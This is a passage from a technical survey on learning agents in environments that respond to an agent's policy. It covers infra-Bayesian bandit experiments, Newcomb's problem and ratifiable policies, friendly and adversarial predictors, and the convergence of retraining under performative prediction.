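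One proposed remedy is a law that the stove burns and that everything else causes at most a certain loss on average. Matolcsi objects that such a law has to specify the period over which to average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer stretches of good and bad luck eventually violates the law. If the period is the agent's whole lifetime, the hypothesis changes with the horizon, which breaks the definition of learnability. Letting hypotheses depend on the horizon would also allow the hypothesis that a stove burns for half of the agent's lifetime and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by touching stoves for half its life.

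In the comments on the essay, Kosoy replied that an agent may have to touch the stove to test hypotheses under which doing so is useful. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story has already seen the stove burn many times, and that a change in the weather should not cancel what it has learned. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound alone does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would follow the optimal policy of some plausible hypothesis, and so would touch the stove only if that policy included doing so. Kosoy also expects that a prior can be both rich enough to contain useful laws and simple enough to compute with, and cites the success of deep learning across many domains as evidence.

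Kosoy then looked for a stronger requirement than low regret. One idea was that the agent should converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true law. But two laws of different precision can both be true, and there may be no policy optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that, with a rich enough prior, an agent can never be sure that touching the stove has no hidden benefit.

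The older theory in Section 4 already gives a stronger guarantee for the alternating sequence. Y does worse than X by 1 in every round, so any algorithm with low external regret must rarely play Y, whether or not a law explains the observations. Requiring low external regret is not a general solution, because it also forces an agent to defect against tit for tat and to take the painkiller. Neither theory supplies a criterion that rules out bad habits but still allows short-term sacrifices that lead to larger gains later.

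### An experiment with trapped arms

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on bandits with two arms. In one test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities in each round. The agent always plays the second arm, which secures 0.4 per round, and does not switch even if the first keeps paying more. They consider this correct because an adversary could be setting a trap. But the worst-case guarantee doesn't require ignoring the evidence. The policy in the proof above also secures nearly 0.4 per round in the long run, and it would move to the first arm if that arm kept paying more.

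The main test involves a possible catastrophe. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one and prepares for the worse of the two worlds, but it has an ordinary prior over which arm is which.

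| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent suffers far fewer catastrophes than a Bayesian agent that considers risk very unlikely. Thompson sampling hardly helps that Bayesian agent, which still has a catastrophe rate of 0.645. But a Bayesian agent with the correct prior does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one, so the difference measures the harm done by a badly wrong prior. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that it doesn't need to estimate the risk.

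In mostly safe worlds, that caution reduces the agent's reward. The arms differ by 0.4 per round, so a median regret of 39.6 equals 99 rounds on the worse arm, compared with one round for the Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent also gathers little evidence that the higher-reward arm is safe, because it avoids that arm. A designer could reduce this loss by giving separate prior weights to a law for safe worlds and a law for risky ones, but the agent's behaviour would then depend on those weights, as a Bayesian agent's does.

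The implementation handles only stateless problems with small sets of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows linearly. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to a prediction of the agent's choice (Section 9).

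## Environments that respond to the policy itself

Most of the environments so far respond to what the agent has done, but policy-dependent environments (Section 1) respond to what it would do, for example because they contain people who have read its source code or dealt with copies of it. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues consider environments that simulate the agent and base their outputs on its hypothetical behaviour. An agent usually has to pay attention to its own behaviour to do well in these environments.

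### When a player is more than an environment

A player who learns about the agent only by watching it is a reactive environment, however clever the player's rule. This may seem wrong, because intuitively another player adapts to the agent's strategy, while an environment adapts only to its actions. But the two differ formally only if the player's moves depend on the agent's policy beyond what its past actions reveal.

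This difference affects whether randomizing can help. In a reactive environment whose rule the agent knows, the reward it can expect at a history $h$ is

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,q(a),$$

where $q(a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ and playing optimally afterwards. A weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the agent may as well take the best action with certainty. For this reason, every such environment has an optimal deterministic policy, as Leike and colleagues note, and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* leaves randomized policies out altogether. If the environment reads the policy, however, $q$ depends on $\pi$ too. Making an action more likely can then lower its value, and a mixture of actions can be strictly better than every deterministic policy.

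In matching pennies (Section 7), the evader wins when the two coins differ. Suppose the agent is the evader and shows heads with probability $p$. If it knows that the opponent will show heads with probability 0.7 after the current history, it wins with probability $0.3p+0.7(1-p)$. Always showing tails wins 70% of the time, and tossing a fair coin wins 50%. Suppose instead that the opponent reads $p$ and shows the side the agent is more likely to show. The agent then wins with probability $\min(p,1-p)$, which is 0 for both deterministic policies and one half for a fair coin.

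An opponent with a built-in copy of one program is still a reactive environment. An agent that does the opposite of what that program would do beats the opponent in every round without randomizing, whereas an opponent that reads the agent's policy would respond to the new policy.

The agent must also know the environment's rule. If it only wants a guarantee for a class of reactive environments, it may need to randomize, as in the guessing game of Section 1, because it is in effect playing against an opponent like Murphy (Section 8).

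Limited memory can be another reason to randomize. *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives an example with two states that the agent cannot tell apart. In each state, one action earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses $R$ and leaves the agent where it is. The losing action is A in one state and B in the other. An agent without memory that always takes the same action soon gets stuck and loses $R$ every round, while one that tosses a coin averages zero. But an agent that remembers its last action can alternate, and after at most one loss it earns $R$ every round. A comparison between deterministic and randomized policies therefore has to allow policies that use the whole history.

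If mixing beats every deterministic policy in this comparison, the environment must depend on the policy. But an environment can depend on the policy even when mixing does not help. For example, against the predictor of Section 1, which cooperates with the same probability $p$ as the agent, the agent's expected score is $1+3p-p^2$ points per round. This is highest at $p=1$, so the best policy is to always cooperate.

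### Newcomb's problem as a learning environment

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known decision problem involving a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor that is usually right has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, but agents who take only the opaque box usually end up with more money.

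A learning agent's behavior in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor predicts. If it predicts the agent's actual choice in each round with 99% accuracy, one-boxing yields $990,000 on average and two-boxing yields $11,000, so an agent that compares the average rewards of its actions learns to one-box. This is an ordinary bandit problem, because the rewards depend only on the action.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that knows the agent's policy but not the outcome of its randomization. They consider this more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudo-randomly while their source code reveals the probabilities. In their version, one-boxing pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 15 or 5. If the agent one-boxes with probability $p$, the box is full with probability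 $p$, whatever the agent ends up doing. One-boxing therefore earns $10p$ on average and two-boxing earns $10p+5$. The policy as a whole earns

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p,$$

so the best policy is to one-box always, for a reward of 10.

An agent that one-boxes 99% of the time and explores two-boxing the other 1% observes an average of 9.9 from one-boxing and 14.9 from two-boxing, so it shifts toward two-boxing. As it does, both averages fall, but two-boxing stays ahead by 5. The agent ends up two-boxing almost always and earns about 5 instead of 10.

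Bell and colleagues see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it has picked. The data may favour careful driving because the drop in accidents outweighs the longer trips. But once many careful cars are on the road and people know that they avoid risks, other drivers cut them off more often. Trips take longer than the experiment suggested, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit. The experiment measured the effect of careful driving under a policy that mixed both styles, but the manufacturer then deployed a policy of always driving carefully.

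Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomb-like decision processes, which are Markov decision processes whose rewards and next-state probabilities may depend on the policy as well as on the state and action. They mostly assume that this dependence is continuous, so that a small change in the policy has a small effect. Continuity is plausible if the environment estimates the policy by sampling its choices, and it guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, suppose the predictor fills the box exactly when $p$ is above one half. The agent then earns $15-5p$ whenever the box is full, so its earnings rise as $p$ falls toward one half, but at one half the box is empty.

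### Ratifiable policies

The agent in these examples is value-based, meaning that it estimates the reward to expect from each action in each state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Let $q_\pi(a\mid s)$ be the true expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ while the environment responds to policy $\pi$. A policy is strongly ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given the policy itself:

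$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad q_\pi(a\mid s)=\max_{a'}q_\pi(a'\mid s).$$

The name comes from ratificationism, the view in philosophical decision theory that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects still look best once one takes the decision as given.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based agent's policy converges, its limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the agent visits infinitely often. They assume that the probability of choosing an action without the highest estimated value goes to zero, and that if the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true values under the limiting policy. Suppose the limiting policy took some action that was worse than another, given that policy. The estimates would eventually rank that action lower, and the probability of taking it would go to zero, so the policy would not have converged there. Standard methods such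 as Q-learning satisfy the second assumption in continuous problems if the agent never stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable, and it is the worst policy available. In Death in Damascus, a problem from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, the agent must spend the next day in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has read the agent's policy and picks a city with the same probabilities. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise, so the problem has the form of matching pennies, and the agent does best by tossing a fair coin. The table also includes an asymmetric version, in which the agent still gets 5 if it meets Death in Aleppo, and a coordination game against an opponent that draws its move from the agent's policy.

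| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Reward | Best policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 5 | Take one box | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | The same | 5 |
| Asymmetric version | Aleppo two thirds of the time | 6.67 | The same | 6.67 |
| Coordination (2 if both play $a$, 1 if both play $b$, else 0) | Always $a$; always $b$; $a$ one third of the time | 2; 1; 0.67 | Always $a$ | 2 |

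Ratifiable policies correspond to familiar solutions in some games. In a zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays best responses to it, every ratifiable policy is a maximin strategy. In a symmetric game against an opponent who uses the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. Newcomb-like processes are more general, because the environment need not respond rationally. For example, Bell and colleagues doubt that human drivers reason rationally about small risks of a crash.

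If the agent eventually stops exploring, a weaker condition applies. The actions it still takes must be equally good given the policy, but an action it no longer takes could be better. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing, so an agent that stopped exploring early enough could keep one-boxing.

Even the weaker condition can exclude the best policy. In another example by Bell and colleagues, the agent plays $a_1$ with probability $p$. Both actions give a reward of $-100(p-\tfrac12)^2$, and $a_1$ adds 1 to that. The best policy sets $p=0.505$ and has an expected reward of about 0.50. But $a_1$'s reward is 1 higher at every $p$, so a value-based agent that keeps exploring can converge only to always playing $a_1$, which gives a reward of −24.

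### When the policy never settles

Every continuous Newcomb-like process has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a value-based agent may not reach it. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except on the small share of moves when it explores. It can never choose between two cities with equal probability, so in Death in Damascus its policy cannot converge if it explores forever. While it stays in Damascus, its estimate for Damascus falls and its occasional trips to Aleppo go well, so it eventually switches to Aleppo. It later switches back for the same reason.

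The agent might still spend half its days in each city, as the optimal policy does, but Death knows each day which city the agent currently favours. With 1% exploration, the agent earns about 0.2 per day, compared with 5 for flipping a coin. Bell and colleagues prove a general result about such agents in one-state problems. If the share of rounds in which the agent takes each action converges, then all actions with a positive long-run share must earn the same reward when the agent takes them with certainty. In Death in Damascus, choosing either city with certainty earns 0.

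A softmax agent can learn to mix. It gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls over time. In simulations of the asymmetric version, these agents reliably learned to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues describe a three-action problem where the only ratifiable policy mixes the actions equally, but an agent that gets close to equal mixing learns to move away from it. They prove that a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges to that mix. They also simulate rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the agent, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The ε-greedy agents move from one favourite action to the next in longer and longer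 cycles, and Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither ε-greedy nor softmax agents converge.

An agent can avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. If it follows each policy long enough for the predictor to detect it, it will see that one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5. The strategic experts algorithm of Section 5 works this way. But there are infinitely many policies, so learning their values also requires a smoothness condition like the one in Section 5 for opponents that respond to recent policies.

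### A predictor with limited accuracy

The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built (Section 8) also evaluates whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability $p$. A predictor with accuracy $\alpha$ reads $p$ and predicts one-boxing with probability

$$p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha).$$

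At $\alpha=1$ this equals $p$, and at $\alpha=0.5$ it is one half whatever the agent does.

The agent receives $10 whenever the predictor predicts one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it two-boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

$$10\big[p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\big]+(1-p)=(20\alpha-11)\,p+11-10\alpha.$$

The reward rises with $p$ when $20\alpha > 11$, so one-boxing with certainty is best if the accuracy is above 0.55, and it earns $10\alpha$. Below 0.55, two-boxing is best and earns $11-10\alpha$. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns $5.50. The threshold is low because the opaque box can hold ten times as much as the transparent one. With Nozick's prizes, the threshold is 0.5005.

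In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy at every accuracy tested. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the optimal policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so these results are about planning. The agent had nothing to learn and did not update its beliefs. The experiment also did not test the worst-case reasoning that distinguishes infra-Bayesianism, because an agent that knows the whole structure has no set of possible environments to guard against. Any planner that computed the expected reward of each policy, including the policy's effect on the prediction, would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent one-boxes for the right reason, whereas evidential decision theory (Section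 7) recommends one-boxing without modelling the causal structure. The experiment cannot distinguish these two kinds of reasoning, because both lead to one-boxing.

### Friends and foes

A predictor may use what it knows to help the agent or to harm it. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, describe both cases with a single number $\beta$. Their environment has a baseline distribution $Q(z)$ over its own choices $z$, which it would use if it knew nothing about the agent. After learning the agent's strategy, it moves to

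$$P(z)\;\propto\;Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)},$$

where $U(z)$ is the reward the agent can expect if the environment chooses $z$. A positive $\beta$ makes choices that help the agent more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The larger $\beta$ is in either direction, the further the environment departs from its baseline. At $\beta=0$ it ignores the agent's strategy.

Ortega and Legg illustrate this with four slot machines. In each round, the machine secretly places a reward behind one of two arms, and the agent gets the reward if it picks that arm. The baseline chance that the reward is behind arm 1 is 40%, and for arm 2 it is 60%. One agent tosses a coin for 1,000 rounds, while another plays arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500. Both use each arm about equally often, but the formula gives them very different average rewards.

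| Machine | $\beta$ | Coin tosses | Arm 1 for certain | Arm 2 for certain | 500 rounds of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Friendly | 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

If the agent chooses by flipping a coin, the machine has nothing to exploit, so all four machines keep to their baselines. An agent that faces a friend should be predictable, because the friend can then put the reward where the agent will look, but against a strong enough foe it should randomize. As $\beta$ goes to minus infinity, the machine becomes the opponent in matching pennies that reads the policy and always picks the response that is worst for the agent.

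The best arm can also change with $\beta$. In another experiment, the arm with the highest average reward also had the least variable reward. The agent mostly chose this arm when the environment was indifferent, but switched to arms with lower averages and more variable rewards when the environment was friendly. In this model, an environment doesn't have to depart as far from its baseline to raise the average of a more variable reward.

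Ortega and Legg also suggest a way to detect whether an environment can "spy" on the agent's strategy. The agent varies its strategy and measures the mutual information $I(\pi;z\mid x)$, which is how much the strategy $\pi$ reveals about the environment's choice $z$ once the agent's action $x$ is known. In the rounds where the agent played arm 1 on the very adversarial machine, the reward was behind that arm 40% of the time if the agent had tossed a coin, and 8% of the time if it had decided on arm 1 in advance. The action was the same in both cases, so the machine must have had information about the strategy. This check also works on environments such as Newcomb's problem, where mixing has no advantage.

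The measure applies to a single round. In repeated play, an opponent that sees only past actions can use them to estimate the agent's strategy, which makes the mutual information positive even without spying. To detect spying, the agent would have to compare rounds with the same history or make further assumptions. Ortega and Legg acknowledge that learning an environment's attitude from past interactions requires assumptions such as stationarity.

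### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictive model can also change the data it is meant to predict, whether or not anyone intends to help or harm the model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that estimates the risk of default on loans. A high estimate leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Applicants may also adjust their applications to the bank's scoring rule. Here the interest rate responds to a single prediction, which is an action, while the applicants respond to the model, which is a policy.

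The theory covers both by letting the distribution of the data, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, depend on the parameters $\theta$ of the deployed model. The same model always produces the same distribution, so earlier models have no lasting effect. With $\ell(z;\theta)$ for the model's loss on a data point $z$, a model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

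$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

A developer who retrains a stable model on the data its deployment produces gets the same model back. Stability is the counterpart of ratifiability, since both require a choice to be best once the environment has responded to it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates stable models to Nash equilibria and optimal models to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy first and anticipates the other's response.

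Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. Each person has a feature $x$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the outcome is 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$. The model predicts this probability as $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and its loss is the squared error. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly predictions influence outcomes. For data produced by $\theta$, the best new parameter is $\mu+\varepsilon\theta$, so the stable model satisfies $\theta=\mu+\varepsilon\theta$. The expected loss of a deployed model is $\tfrac14-2\mu\theta+(1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$. This gives

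$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable parameter is 0.25. For people with $x=+1$, the stable model correctly predicts a probability of 75%, and its average loss is 0.1875. The optimal parameter is one third. That model predicts 83% for the same people when the true probability is 77%, but its average loss is lower, at 0.1833. Its exaggerated predictions move the true probabilities closer to 0 or 1, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

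### When retraining converges

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. If the developer in the coin example starts with $\theta=0$ and retrains on ample data each time, the parameter goes from 0 to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. Each round reduces the distance from 0.25 to a fifth of what it was.

Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence under three conditions:

- The loss curves upward in $\theta$ at a rate of at least $c$ for every data point (strong convexity).
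- The gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $b$ times any change in the parameters or the data (smoothness).
- Changing the parameters by a distance $r$ moves the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon r$, measured by how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other (sensitivity).

A change in the parameters then moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much, and a change in the data moves the best-fitting parameters by at most $b/c$ times as much. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\rho=\varepsilon b/c$. If $\rho<1$, there is exactly one stable model, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the rate of convergence as

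$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert\le\rho^{\,t}\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert.$$

Retraining can fail if any of the three conditions is not met. Suppose a model predicts a single number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if $\theta$ is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. Such jumps in the outcome occur in practice. Schools in Wisconsin offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

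Retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable model is close to every optimal one if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $c$ and the loss is also limited in how fast it changes with the data. But according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining converges to the worst model available in some problems with $\rho$ between one half and 1. For example, let the loss be $\tfrac12\theta^2-z\theta$, with data $z=0.75\,\theta$. Retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75 each time, so $\theta$ approaches 0. The loss of a deployed model is $-\tfrac14\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. The developer arrives at the worst model by improving the fit at every step, much as the value-based agent arrives at two-boxing.

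### Stable mixtures of models

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when $\rho$ exceeds 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which has no known efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model. The transition is abrupt, since for accuracy $\delta$ the problem is already hard when $\rho$ exceeds 1 by a certain multiple of $\delta$. They also give an efficient algorithm for an excess of order $\delta^4$. A 2025 algorithm by Diakonikolas handles an excess of order $\delta$, but its running time grows faster as $\delta$ shrinks.

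Randomizing removes this obstacle, as it does in Death in Damascus. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) consider a developer who draws a model at random from a mixture for each use, while people respond to the model drawn. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the resulting data. They prove that any online learning algorithm with low external regret produces a nearly stable mixture. The developer runs the algorithm for $T$ rounds and then picks one of its $T$ models at random, and in expectation the mixture falls short of stability by at most the algorithm's average regret. Perdomo proved a similar result in 2025 for binary outcomes, where predictions influence the outcomes but not people's features.

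The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, because external regret and stability are both defined by comparison with how a fixed alternative would have done on the data that actually arrived. In the example without a stable model, a developer who fits each new model to all past data gets models that approach one half, which is also the optimal prediction. In general, however, a stable mixture need not be optimal, because stability ignores how the data would have changed under the alternative. External regret is misleading in the painkiller example of Section 4 for the same reason.

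This method may require many deployments. A social media platform can collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but may be able to deploy only a few dozen new models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) presents an algorithm for convex losses that repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible models. With $d$ parameters and accuracy $\delta$, it needs $d\log(1/\delta)$ deployments, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the earlier method needed a number polynomial in $1/\delta$. Each further digit of accuracy adds a roughly fixed number of deployments instead of multiplying the total. The paper also proves that, for high accuracy, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

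If the loss and the data satisfy the conditions for retraining and $\rho$ is at most 1, the developer can average the parameters of the models in the algorithm's mixture to get a single model that is approximately stable. This holds even when $\rho=1$, where retraining can fail. It also holds in the example with $z=0.75\,\theta$, where the average is near 0, which is the only stable model and has the highest loss.
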